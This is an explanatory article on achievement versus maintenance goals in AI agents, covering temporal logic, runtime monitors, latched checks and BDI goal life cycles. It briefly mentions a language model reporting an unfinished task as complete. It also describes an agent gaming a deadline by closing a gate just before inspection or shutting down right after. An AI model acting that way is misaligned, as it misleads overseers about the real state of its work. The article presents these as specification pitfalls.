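# Goals to achieve and goals to maintain: what an agent does once its goal is satisfied

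## What separates a goal to achieve from a goal to maintain?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, usually a robot or a computer program, that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Engineers often state the goal as a predicate, a condition that is true or false of the world at a given moment, such as "the book is on the sofa" or "the battery is more than half full". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robot planning, describes the standard arrangement, in which some predicates describe the present state, others describe the state the robot must bring about, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first to the second.

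A predicate states a condition, but not when or for how long it must be true. An achievement goal, such as posting a letter, is satisfied if the condition is true once. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a toddler away from the stove, requires the condition to hold at every moment, so a single lapse violates it for good.

For example, an agent might control the motor of a flood gate on a river. Its goal predicate, p, is "the gate is closed". A surge of water or a boatman with a key can also open the gate. An inspector logs the state of the gate once a day.

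### Four forms of the same goal

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. In it, F means "at some time, now or later" and G means "at all times from now on". Putting one or two of these operators in front of p gives four goals for the same gate. Suppose the agent takes up its goal on day 1, and the log for the first five days is open, closed, closed, open, closed.

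| Goal | Formula | What it requires | After five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | F p | The gate is closed on at least one day | Satisfied since day 2 |
| Maintenance | G p | The gate is closed on every day | Violated since day 1 |
| Reach-and-hold | FG p | There is a day from which the gate is closed every day | Undecided |
| Restoration | GF p | For every day, the gate is closed on that day or a later one | Undecided |

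Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, connect the formulas with engineering aims. F expresses reachability and G expresses safety. FG suits stability, where a system must settle and stay settled. GF suits surveillance, where a patrol robot must keep returning to a room.

The achievement goal is finished on day 2, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The maintenance goal failed before the motor could turn, because the gate was open on day 1. To avoid this trivial failure, a sensible operator would apply the goal only from the first closing. The goal is then met on days 2 and 3 and fails on day 4.

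The open gate on day 4 does not violate the reach-and-hold goal. It shows only that the lasting closure did not begin on day 2, and that closure may instead have begun on day 5. The restoration goal is not violated either, since the gate closed again on day 5, but the gate must also close again after every future lapse. A finite log is never enough to determine whether either goal is met, because the gate could afterwards stay closed forever, which would satisfy both, or stay open forever, which would violate both. A gate that opens and closes on alternate days forever satisfies the restoration goal (GF p) but violates the reach-and-hold goal (FG p).

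The four forms are strictly ordered by strength. Any history that satisfies G p also satisfies FG p, any that satisfies FG p also satisfies GF p, and any that satisfies GF p also satisfies F p. None of these implications holds in reverse.

There is also a lopsidedness in what a log can show. It can prove an achievement goal satisfied but never violated, because an agent that has left the gate open for ten years may still close it tomorrow. It can prove a maintenance goal violated but never satisfied, so the day on which the agent could report success does not arrive. Time limits change this. "Closed by day 3" can fail, and "closed until the flood warning ends" can succeed. Most people who give such an instruction probably have a limit of this kind in mind, whether or not they mention it. (All this supposes that the log is right; what an agent can establish through its own sensors is a further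 question.)

### How easily the forms get mixed up

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students of applied logic, and 29 researchers who had encountered temporal logic before, to translate English sentences into formulas. 47% of the students' answers and 28% of the researchers' answers were wrong. The most common error in both groups was leaving out G, the operator that requires a condition to hold at every moment, so that the formula constrained only one moment. The percentages are rough, because the researchers gave only 58 answers in total and the students came from one course at one university. The type of error matters more here than its exact frequency, because leaving out G turns a maintenance goal into a weaker one.

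Some respondents make a rarer error with the reach-and-hold goal. They read "eventually always" eagerly, as if the condition had to hold forever from the first moment it holds. On that reading, the gate's log fails the goal on day 4, because the first closing did not last. The eager version is a legitimate goal, and temporal logic can express it as ¬p U G p, meaning the gate is open until it is closed for good. It is much stricter than FG p, which allows the gate to close and reopen any finite number of times before it closes for good.

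Specialists can also write one kind of goal when they mean the other. Tumova and colleagues illustrate the logic with a robot that must, among other things, avoid a floor coated with epoxy. They write this requirement as ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot satisfies that by being off the epoxy at a single moment, so the misplaced negation turns a maintenance goal into an achievement goal. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which means "always off the epoxy".

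### What ordinary instructions leave open

Ordinary instructions contain no operators. "Secure the site" might mean locking every door once and going home, or staying until morning. Programming agents are commonly asked to "get the tests passing", where the tests are automated checks on a piece of software. If this is an achievement goal, one run without failures satisfies it. A team that adds new code every hour probably wants more than that, but may tolerate an occasional failing hour as long as somebody fixes the problem, which makes the request a restoration goal.

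"Keep the room at 20 degrees" sounds like a maintenance goal, but it cannot be met literally because the temperature will miss exactly 20 within minutes. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) uses the thermostat as an example of a maintenance goal and defines the goal by an interval of acceptable temperatures. If p is "the room is between 19 and 21 degrees", a heater that acts before the temperature leaves that range can keep p true at all times (G p). A heater that switches on only after the temperature drops below 19 can at best make p true again each time it fails (GF p).

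Many instructions combine the two kinds of goal. Quartey's robot has to bring a book to the sofa, perhaps while staying out of part of the room. A goal that describes only the final state can't require the robot to avoid that region along the way, so the full instruction needs an achievement goal joined to a maintenance goal: F sofa ∧ G ¬region. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover that carries out experiments while always keeping enough charge to drive back to base. These goals can conflict. If finishing an experiment would drain the battery too far, Harland and colleagues think it rational to suspend or abandon the experiment.

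Sometimes maintenance begins only after the agent has achieved something. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes an assistant program that books a meeting. The program must get the meeting into everyone's calendar, and because calendars change, the participants must also remain available until the meeting takes place. The formula for this goal is F(scheduled ∧ (available U occurs)), where F means "eventually" and U means "until". Because of the F, the formula can still come true if a participant drops out and the program finds a new time.

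In English, it can be unclear which part of an instruction a maintenance condition applies to. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) contains the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", for which two formulas count as correct. In the first, the ban on A applies only if the robot heads for C, while in the second it applies whatever the destination. A robot that drives through A and reaches B in time therefore satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

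### Where the distinction comes from

Three fields drew the distinction, each for its own purpose. Temporal logic supplied the notation. Amir Pnueli introduced it into computer science in 1977, and computer scientists first used it to state what a program must eventually do and what it must never do.

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has names for the two kinds of goal. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* traces the distinction to 1993 work by Dardenne and colleagues on a method called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". In KAOS, analysts label each goal with a verb. Achieve goals generate behaviour, since something has to happen for them to come true, while Maintain goals restrict it, such as by requiring train doors to stay closed while the train is moving. Cease and Avoid are the negative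 counterparts. Each verb stands for a pattern in temporal logic, and van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* notes that this lets non-experts use the logic without knowing it.

The KAOS verb Achieve does not quite match F p. Its usual pattern is "whenever P, eventually Q", as in "whenever a train is on one block of track, it eventually reaches the next", and the obligation returns each time P does. If P is "the gate is open" and Q is "the gate is closed", the pattern is logically equivalent to the restoration goal GF p. So a goal labeled Achieve in a requirements document may be one the system never finishes.

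Agent programming, in which programmers build agents from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, tied the distinction to behaviour. According to Harland and colleagues, an agent drops an achievement goal once it reaches the desired state but keeps a maintenance goal indefinitely. Dastani and colleagues further divide maintenance into reactive and proactive. In reactive maintenance, the agent repairs a lapse after it happens, such as by closing the gate after it swings open. In proactive maintenance, the agent anticipates the lapse and prevents it, for instance by clearing driftwood before it can jam the gate.

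It is disputed whether any of the formulas captures what people mean by "maintain". In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues reject G p as too strong, arguing that maintaining something implies that it sometimes lapses and has to be restored. They find that GF p fits better but is still too strong. For example, if a customer-service department's goal is an empty inbox, a diligent clerk may receive so much mail that the inbox never empties. The clerk then fails GF p, just as one who never opened a message would. Baral, Eiter and colleagues instead propose k-maintainability, under which an agent maintains p if it can make p true within k steps whenever the environment leaves it alone for that long. By this standard, a crew that needs two hours to close the flood gate is maintaining the goal of a closed gate even if vandals interfere every hour and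 the gate never shuts.

This is a fair way to assess the crew, but it doesn't do much to protect the town, which floods regardless. k-maintainability is a property of how the agent acts in its environment, whereas the four formulas concern only what happens to the gate. GF p can also be too weak, since a gate that closes for one day each year satisfies it.

### From a goal to a choice of action

Each of the four forms divides complete histories of the gate into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. To choose what to do, an agent also needs a policy, which is a rule that gives its action in every situation, such as "run the motor whenever the gate is open". Because the river is unpredictable, one policy can lead to many histories, each with some probability.

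An expected-utility maximiser assigns each history a number, its utility. A policy's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each weighted by the probability of that history under the policy, and the agent picks the policy with the highest sum. The simplest way to connect this with a goal predicate is to assign utility 1 to every history that satisfies the goal and 0 to every other. A policy's expected utility is then the probability that the goal is satisfied under that policy.

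Discounting makes later outcomes count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a benefit one day away has 0.9 of its full value, and a benefit two days away has 0.81. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error to increase its total numerical reward, which is usually discounted.

The difference between achieving and maintaining reappears in the choice of reward. Suppose the agent receives one unit of reward the first time the gate closes and nothing afterwards. Counting day 1 at full value, the five-day log is worth 0.9. If the agent instead receives one unit for every day the gate is closed, the same log is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.656, or about 2.37, and a gate that is closed every day for ever is worth 10. The daily reward is less strict than G p, since the lapse on day 4 reduces the total by 0.729 and leaves all later rewards within reach. It also has no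 point of completion. Molina makes the same distinction between goals that are conditions on the world and preferences to optimise. A preference ranks the alternatives but does not specify when the agent has done enough.

On day 2 of the log, the gate closes for the first time. The motor still works and the river is still rising. The agent could switch itself off, turn to something else, go back to check the latch, or weld the gate shut. Now that p has become true, what does each form of the goal give the agent reason to do?

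## Can an agent ever know that its goal is satisfied?

On the evening of day 2, the agent's log has two entries, open and closed. To decide whether to stop, the agent needs a satisfaction check, a procedure for telling whether it has met its goal. The achievement goal requires nothing more, but the other three forms also depend on days that the log doesn't cover yet.

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies checks of this kind. It attaches a program called a monitor to a running system, and the monitor reads the system's states one by one and gives a verdict after each. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts:

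- true, if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the goal;
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

A finite record is a prefix, or beginning, of a longer history. It is a good prefix if it yields "true" and a bad prefix if it yields "false". No continuation of the record can change either verdict, so the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches one.

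For the achievement goal (F p), the monitor returns "undecided" on day 1 and "true" on day 2, and can then stop. For the maintenance goal (G p), applied from the first closing, it returns "undecided" on days 2 and 3 and "false" on day 4. It could never have returned "true" for this goal, however long the gate stayed shut.

### Why some goals never get a verdict

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguish two classes of requirement. A safety property forbids some bad event. If the event happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can make up for it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, which remains possible after any finite sequence of events. The maintenance goal is a safety property. The other three goals are liveness properties, so no finite log can prove that any of them has been violated.

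Only one of those three, F p, can be proved satisfied. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a requirement a guarantee property if a finite record can always confirm that it has been met. They also show that infinitely many guarantee properties can combine into a requirement that is not one. "The gate closes on at least 100 days" is a guarantee property, as it would be with any other number. The restoration goal (GF p) combines all of these requirements because it demands closings without end, and no finite log can confirm that. The reach-and-hold goal (FG p) can't be confirmed either, but for a different reason. It is satisfied once a permanent closure begins, but on that day a permanent closure looks the same as a temporary one.

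Bauer and colleagues call a log ugly if no continuation of it can produce a verdict. For both FG p and GF p, even an empty log is ugly, so the monitor can never reach a verdict. The monitor for GF p reduces to a one-state machine that outputs "undecided" whatever it reads. Such goals are common in practice. When Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications, 43 were one-state machines like this. Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged", which has the same form as the usual Achieve goal in KAOS.

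Some monitors give a more informative answer than "undecided". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced one with four verdicts in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that this monitor returns "presumably true" for a safety property that nothing has violated yet and "presumably false" for a guarantee property that nothing has satisfied yet. On day 3, the gate's maintenance goal is therefore presumably true. This verdict is useful to an operator reading a dashboard, but the agent can't use it to decide when to stop, because the goal can still be violated the next morning, as it is here.

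An agent also can't confirm that it has satisfied a goal that combines something to achieve with something to maintain indefinitely. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a robot that must bring a book to the sofa and stay out of one region (F sofa ∧ G ¬region), the delivery is the liveness property and the ban is the safety property. After the robot delivers the book, the monitor's verdict is still "undecided", because the robot could enter the region later. If the ban applies only until delivery (¬region U sofa), the monitor returns "true" when the book arrives. An operator who wants the robot to report completion should therefore say when the ban ends.

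### Running until the goal is satisfied

An agent program might repeat three steps: look at the gate, exit if the verdict is "true", and otherwise do whatever the goal requires. With F p, the program exits on day 2. With G p, it never exits, because the verdict is "undecided" as long as the gate stays closed and permanently "false" after a lapse.

A programmer might change the rule so that the program exits on any final verdict. The agent with G p then exits only if it fails, so an agent that guards the gate perfectly works forever. With FG p and GF p, the program doesn't exit under either rule. The programmer could also make the program exit whenever the gate is closed at the moment of checking. This ends the loop, but it replaces the maintenance goal with an achievement goal.

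These results assume an observer who can't rule out any future. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, relaxes the assumption by giving the monitor a model of the system. The monitor returns "true" if the goal holds in every history that the system could produce and that fits the observations. In one of Bollig's examples, the goal is that no error ever occurs. The system runs uneventfully for a while, then emits either an error or a harmless signal, and after that can emit neither. Once the harmless signal appears, the model rules out any later error, so the monitor returns "true" even though the goal covers the whole future.

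The agent could have the same kind of knowledge about the gate. Suppose it knows that engineers will brick up the channel at the end of the season, with the gate shut behind the bricks. Once they have, FG p and GF p are satisfied, and so is G p if there has been no lapse since the first closing. An agent can know that it has met an open-ended maintenance goal, but only if it knows that further lapses are impossible.

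### What a deadline changes

A time limit lets a maintenance goal have a good prefix (no lapse through the last day) and an achievement goal have a bad prefix (a gate that is still open on the last day).

In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study what the formulas mean if a history has a last moment. F p then means that p is true at some point up to the end, and G p means that p is true all the way to the end. FG p and GF p both mean that p is true at the last moment. If the gate is closed at the last moment, then it stays closed from that moment on, if not from an earlier one, and at every moment it is either closed or will be closed later. If the gate is open at the last moment, both formulas are false.

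The table applies this to the gate's log of open, closed, closed, open, closed, with G p again starting at the first closing.

| Goal | Log continues after day 5 | Day 3 is the last day | Day 4 is the last day | Day 5 is the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F p | True | True | True | True |
| G p | False | True | False | False |
| FG p | Undecided | True | False | True |
| GF p | Undecided | True | False | True |

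Amjad and colleagues warn against using this logic for a system that is still running. The system's behaviour continues after the observation ends, so a verdict reached by treating today as the last day can change tomorrow. In the table, the verdict on FG p would change from true to false and back on consecutive days.

A deadline can also weaken a goal more than the operator intended. An agent that must satisfy FG p or GF p by day 5 can leave the gate open for four days and close it just before the inspector arrives. An operator who cares about the days before the inspection could instead set a deadline for each repair, such as "whenever the gate is open, it is closed again by the next day". Any history with two open days in a row is then a bad prefix, so the agent can fail. There is still no good prefix, which seems right for a duty with no end date.

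It also matters whether the deadline cuts off the agent's history or the gate's. If the record ends when the agent switches itself off, an agent with the goal FG p can satisfy it by closing the gate on day 2 and shutting down at once, whatever the river does that night. To prevent this, the operator has to define the goal over the gate's history, which continues after the agent shuts down.

### Latched and re-evaluated checks

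An agent program can store the result of a satisfaction check or recompute it each time. With a latched check, the program records "achieved" the first time p is true and never tests p again. With a re-evaluated check, the program tests p against the current state every time, so it can detect when p later becomes false.

In the gate's log, the lapse happens during the night before day 4. The latched check recorded success on day 2, so on day 4 it still returns "achieved" and the motor stays off. The re-evaluated check detects that the gate is open on the morning of day 4 and starts the motor, and the gate is closed again by day 5.

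Robot programmers choose between the two in behavior trees, which are control programs arranged as a tree of conditions and actions. At short intervals, a signal called a tick travels down from the root, and each part it reaches reports its status as success, failure or running. A part called a sequence runs several steps in order. *BehaVerify* (2022) explains that a sequence with memory skips steps that have already reported success, while one without memory starts again from the first step at each tick.

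Suppose the gate agent runs a sequence, closing the gate and then pumping the streets dry, and the gate reopens while the pumps are running. If the sequence has memory, the agent skips the gate and keeps pumping while the river flows in. Without memory, the next tick starts at the gate, so the agent closes it before it returns to pumping. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) treats this ability to react as one of the main strengths of behavior trees and considers trees without it to be of limited use.

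The textbook also points out that a tree without memory can behave like one with memory if the programmer adds suitable conditions. A latched check of "the gate is closed" is equivalent to a re-evaluated check of "the gate has been closed at some time". F p requires exactly this condition, so the latch is correct for an achievement goal, and an agent that restarts the motor on day 4 is doing work its goal does not require. The latch is a mistake if the operator wanted the gate to stay closed.

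For FG p and GF p, the agent has to keep checking for as long as lapses remain possible. Much everyday software works this way. One example is Kubernetes, a system that manages programs running on clusters of computers. Its documentation page *Controllers* compares its control loops to a thermostat. Each loop runs without end, comparing the current state with the desired state and making or requesting changes to bring them closer together.

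An agent that repeatedly checks its goal can still miss changes between checks. If a boatman opens the gate at midnight and closes it at three, an agent that looks only in the morning will see no sign that it was opened.

### When the agent's belief is wrong

So far the log has been correct. In practice an agent acts on its beliefs about the gate, which come from sensors and can be wrong. Dastani and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their proofs that an agent program satisfies its goals apply to the "belief trace", the sequence of things the agent believes at each step. If the agent believes that the gate is closed, the gate counts as closed in the proof. They also make a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the agent's beliefs don't imply as false, so an agent with no information about the gate is treated as if it believed the gate was open.

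Some monitors distinguish an unknown answer from a negative one. The monitor in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) has six possible verdicts. One of them means that the answer is unknown and the monitor will never observe a violation, though one might still occur where it can't see. Bollig gives an example of an error that leaves no visible trace. Similarly, an agent that can observe its motor but not the gate might never get the verdict "true", even for F p.

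A goal may or may not be done, and the agent may or may not believe it is done, which gives four combinations. For F p, "done" means that the gate has closed at least once. The other goals have no point at which they are done, so the table uses the nearest equivalent. For G p, this is that there has been no lapse since the gate first closed. For FG p and GF p, it is that the gate is closed now.

| Situation | F p | G p | FG p | GF p |
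|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done, believed done | Stops, correctly | Keeps guarding the gate | Keeps checking and guarding | Keeps checking |
| Done, believed not done | Runs the motor needlessly | Gives up on a goal it has not failed | Runs the motor needlessly | Runs the motor needlessly |
| Not done, believed done | Stops too early | Guards a goal it has already failed | Leaves the gate open until a check reveals the lapse | Leaves the gate open until a check reveals the lapse |
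| Not done, believed not done | Runs the motor | Gives up, since the goal has failed | Runs the motor | Runs the motor |

The agent with G p gives up because it believes that a lapse has already made the goal impossible, so closing the gate again would gain nothing. Few operators would want it to give up, which is a reason to doubt that they mean G p literally when they say "keep it closed".

The worst error for an agent with the goal F p is to believe falsely that the goal is satisfied, because the agent then stops and no later check corrects it. A language model makes this error when it reports an unfinished task as complete. A latch also makes the error more likely over time. Suppose the motor has burnt out with the gate open, and each day the sensor has an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong reading. An agent that looks once a day and stops at the first reading of "closed" has a 79%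 chance of recording a false success within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). An agent that re-evaluates every day is wrong on 1.5 of those days on average, and usually corrects itself the next day.

For a maintenance goal, the permanent verdict is "false", so the corresponding error is to declare failure wrongly. With the same sensor and a gate that never opens, an agent that accepts the first reading of "open" has a 79% chance of making this error within 30 days. Requiring two such readings in a row reduces the chance to about 7%. Requiring more would reduce it further but never to zero, so an agent that insisted on certainty would keep checking forever.

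All of these figures assume that the errors are independent. If the sensor has jammed at "closed", or somebody has tampered with it, repeating the check gives the same wrong answer every morning, and two readings in a row are no better than one. The agent then needs evidence from another source, such as the water level in the town.

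## How do classical agent programs handle a goal that has come true?

On day 2 the sensor reports that the gate is closed, and the agent believes the report. The program determines what happens to the goal next. The most detailed designs belong to the BDI (belief, desire and intention) family, which dates from the 1980s and takes its vocabulary from the philosophy of action. BDI researchers largely agree that an agent should delete an achievement goal once it comes true. They have proposed several designs for maintenance goals, which lead to quite different behaviour at the gate.

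### Beliefs, plans and the cycle that connects them

A BDI agent stores its beliefs about the world in a belief base and its plans in a plan library. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham give each plan three parts: the goal it serves, a condition under which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. The gate agent might have two plans for closing the gate, one that runs the motor if it has power and one that calls out a crew with a hand crank if it doesn't. An intention is a plan that the agent has committed to carrying out.

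Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, write the agent's cycle out as an algorithm:

1. Read the sensors, update the beliefs, and record each change as an event.
2. Test the condition of every goal in progress against the beliefs, and drop the goals that have come true.
3. Take one event, such as a new goal or a changed belief, and choose a plan for it.
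4. Choose one intention, carry out its next action, and return to step 1.

Since step 2 comes before the choice of an action, the agent never acts on a goal that it believes finished. The order of testing within step 2 also matters. Suppose the agent needs power to close the gate and a new fuse to get power. It stacks these two goals on top of the original one and tests from the bottom up. If the current swings the gate shut while the agent is fetching the fuse, the agent drops all three goals at once.

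The cycle has no exit, so the agent keeps running after it drops a goal. Even with no goals left, it still reads its sensors and can take on new goals.

A programmer can also end a goal with a separate command instead of relying on the goal condition. In one example from Bordini and colleagues, an agent collects bids for a task until everyone has answered or four seconds have passed. Its goal condition is the constant "false", which no belief can satisfy, and a separate command ends the goal when either event occurs. The rules for reacting to bids belong to this goal and end with it, so the agent does not react to late bids. Similarly, if the gate agent's rule for clearing driftwood is part of its plan for closing the gate, the agent stops clearing driftwood once the gate has closed.

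### When an achievement goal ends

In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the classic rule for when an agent drops a goal. In their theory, an agent with a persistent goal p believes that p is false and wants it to become true. It keeps the goal until it believes that p is true or never will be. Both conditions concern belief, so a faulty sensor can make an agent drop the goal of closing a gate while the gate is still open.

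Sardina and Padgham compare this with other degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, as Cohen and Levesque require. An open-minded agent does the same, and also drops a goal when the original reason for it no longer holds.

Agent languages differ in how they handle a subgoal that the agent cannot currently achieve. Suppose a thirsty agent goes to buy soda and finds that the shop has only water. Sardina and Padgham note that an agent written in the older language AgentSpeak may give up on quenching its thirst, while one written in CAN may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. Their own language lets the agent give up on soda and buy water instead.

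Many early BDI languages could not apply Cohen and Levesque's rule because they represented a goal only as a procedure. If the procedure is "run the motor for two minutes", the agent has finished after two minutes even if a log is holding the gate open. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues argue in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that a program needs both the procedure and a description of the state it should produce. They write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans in P, and fail if f becomes true". For the gate, s is "the gate is closed", P contains the motor plan and the crew plan, and f might be "the gate has come off its hinges".

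Such a goal goes through the following steps:

- **Adoption.** If s is already true, the goal succeeds immediately and the agent does nothing.
- **Pursuit.** Otherwise the agent starts a suitable plan and watches for s and f while it works.
- **Retrying.** If the plan ends and neither s nor f is true, the agent chooses a plan again from wherever it now stands. It does this even if every step of the first plan went as intended.
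- **Dropping.** As soon as s or f becomes true, the agent abandons whatever remains of the plan and drops the goal.

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. It reaches the chair, but somebody moves the chair too far from the table, so the cat plans a new route via a shelf. On the shelf it happens to find food. It eats and abandons the rest of the route, because its goal was to reach food and the table was only a means.

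In a variation, the person moves the food instead of the chair. The cat's plan works, but it takes the cat to an empty table. The cat still has its goal, so it has to look for the food elsewhere.

Execution of the goal stops if, and only if, the success condition s or the failure condition f becomes true. The choice of f matters because if the gate can no longer close for a reason f doesn't cover, the agent will keep trying its plans forever. The agent re-evaluates s constantly while the goal exists. Once s becomes true, the goal is deleted and nothing prompts the agent to check s again, so the effect is the same as a latched check.

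Deleting a goal once it comes true can leave clean-up undone. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes dropping a goal, which halts its plans, from aborting it, which first runs a clean-up routine. A Mars rover that aborts an experiment, for example, might notify mission control before it gives up. In this design, a goal that succeeds is dropped without clean-up. If the gate agent has opened an inspection hatch to reach the motor and the gate then falls shut by luck, the agent drops the rest of the plan. That includes the step that would have closed the hatch. A programmer who wants the hatch closed has to make that a separate goal or part of s.

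### A language in which nobody can want what they already have

The programming language GOAL makes deleting achieved goals part of the definition of an agent. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues describe an agent's mental state as a pair (Σ, Γ), its set of beliefs Σ and its set of goals Γ. No goal in Γ may follow from the beliefs in Σ, so an agent that believes φ cannot also have φ as a goal (Bφ → ¬Gφ). When the sensor reading adds "the gate is closed" to the beliefs, the goal "the gate is closed" has to leave Γ in the same step. The agent doesn't need the language's drop command to remove it.

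The rule does not restore a goal that stops being true. If the gate reopens and the agent notices, it drops "the gate is closed" from its beliefs, but nothing adds it back to the goals, since an agent can disbelieve something without having it as a goal.

Separate goals also differ from a combined one in that the agent can achieve them at different times. Suppose its goals are "the gate is closed" and "the streets are dry". It can close the gate, drop that goal, and finish pumping the streets dry a week later, when the gate is open again. De Boer and colleagues allow this deliberately, so that an agent can want to be at home and want to be at the cinema without wanting to be in both places at once.

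The outcome changes if the agent has the single goal "the gate is closed and the streets are dry". GOAL requires Γ to include every consequence of a goal, except those the agent already believes. When the gate closes, "the gate is closed" leaves Γ, but the combined goal stays because the streets are still wet. If the gate then reopens, the agent no longer believes "the gate is closed", which still follows from the combined goal and so returns to Γ. The agent therefore has reason to close the gate whenever it reopens, until the gate is closed and the streets are dry at the same time. It then drops the combined goal and both its parts.

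### Maintaining a condition by achieving it repeatedly

GOAL's rule excludes ordinary maintenance goals. From day 2 the agent believes the gate is closed, so it can't have a closed gate as a goal exactly when the operator wants the gate guarded.

One solution is to store a rule that creates a new achievement goal after each lapse. Sardina and Padgham give their agents a "motivation library" for such rules. In their example, a cleaning robot may adopt the goal of a clean room whenever it believes that the room is dirty and it isn't busy. The robot drops each cleaning goal when the room is clean or other work comes up, but the rule stays in the library. If the robot always notices the dirt and eventually removes it, this series of achievement goals (F p) satisfies the restoration goal (GF p).

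Programmers often make an agent maintain a condition without writing down any goal. In traditional BDI languages, a low-battery reading can trigger a plan that sends a robot to its charger. Bordini and colleagues point out that the robot is following a maintenance goal, to keep the charge above some threshold, but only the designer knows this. Because the goal isn't in the program, the agent can't weigh it against its other goals when they conflict.

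An explicit maintenance goal needs its own rule for when to end. *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance*, by Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues, reports one from Kumar and Cohen. If an agent has the goal of maintaining a condition p and does not believe p, it adopts the goal of eventually making p true. It gives up the maintenance goal when it believes that maintaining p is impossible or that the goal no longer matters. Believing that p is true does not end the maintenance goal, though it would end an achievement goal.

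*Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) extends the idea to promises between agents. Like Baral and colleagues, they find "always p" too strict, since a gardener who promises a green lawn may let it turn brown and then restore it. They also add a discharge condition that ends the commitment, such as repaying a mortgage in full. For their proofs, they assume that no maintenance goal stays under repair forever, which is a strong assumption if, for example, vandals keep reopening a gate that the agent must keep closed.

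### The states of a goal

Harland and colleagues combine both kinds of goal in one life cycle with five states. A maintenance goal in their system has a condition to maintain, a repair goal for when the condition lapses, a preventive goal for when a lapse is predicted, and conditions for success and failure. The table gives the main transitions between states.

| State | What the agent does | Next state of an achievement goal | Next state of a maintenance goal |
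|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nothing yet | Active | Monitoring |
| Monitoring | Checks the condition, runs no plan | Never in this state | Active, after a lapse or a prediction of one |
| Active | Works on the goal | Dropped after success or failure | Monitoring, after a successful repair |
| Suspended | Leaves the goal paused | Active or Pending | Monitoring, Active or Pending |
| Aborting | Cleans up | Dropped | Dropped |

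The agent can also decide to abort or drop a goal in any of the first four states, or to suspend it unless it is already suspended. The agent handles changes of state before plans, so it responds to a lapse at the gate before taking its next step on anything else.

On day 4, the maintenance goal moves from Monitoring to Active and creates a repair goal, "the gate is closed". This is an ordinary achievement goal with its own life cycle. The agent runs the motor and drops the repair goal once the gate closes. The maintenance goal then returns to Monitoring until the next lapse.

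Harland and colleagues give the example of a rover that must keep its battery charge at 10% or more. If the charge falls below that, the repair goal is to reach 30%. The higher target is useful because a rover that stopped charging at 10% would fall below the threshold again almost as soon as it moved, and would constantly have to recharge. The maintenance goal has no success condition, so it lasts until the battery fails.

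An agent does not protect the condition in a maintenance goal while that goal is pending or suspended. If an operator suspends the goal so that a barge can pass, and nobody resumes it, the gate can stay open indefinitely without triggering a repair. The agent may set a condition for reconsidering a suspended goal, such as "the barge has passed", but it must then notice when that condition is met.

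### Acting before the lapse

Most earlier work on maintenance goals, according to Harland and colleagues, covered only the reactive kind, in which the agent waits for the condition to fail. They adopt a proactive version from work by Simon Duff and others. If C is the condition and π(¬C) means that the agent predicts C will become false, the maintenance goal becomes active when

¬C ∨ (C ∧ π(¬C)).

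The first part covers a lapse that has happened, and the second covers one that the agent expects. The two can require different responses. The rover charges to 30% after a lapse, but to 60% when it acts on a prediction. If the preventive goal fails, the agent doesn't automatically fall back on the repair goal, so a programmer who wants that has to write it into the preventive plan.

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, describe a robot called Alpha that searches for survivors of an air crash. Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left, and the place it still has to search is at least 15 minutes away. Its battery is not yet too low, but Alpha recharges first because it could not otherwise get there, search and return. A reactive agent would set off and discover the problem far from the charger. Reactive maintenance works badly when letting a goal lapse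 uses up what the agent needs to restore it.

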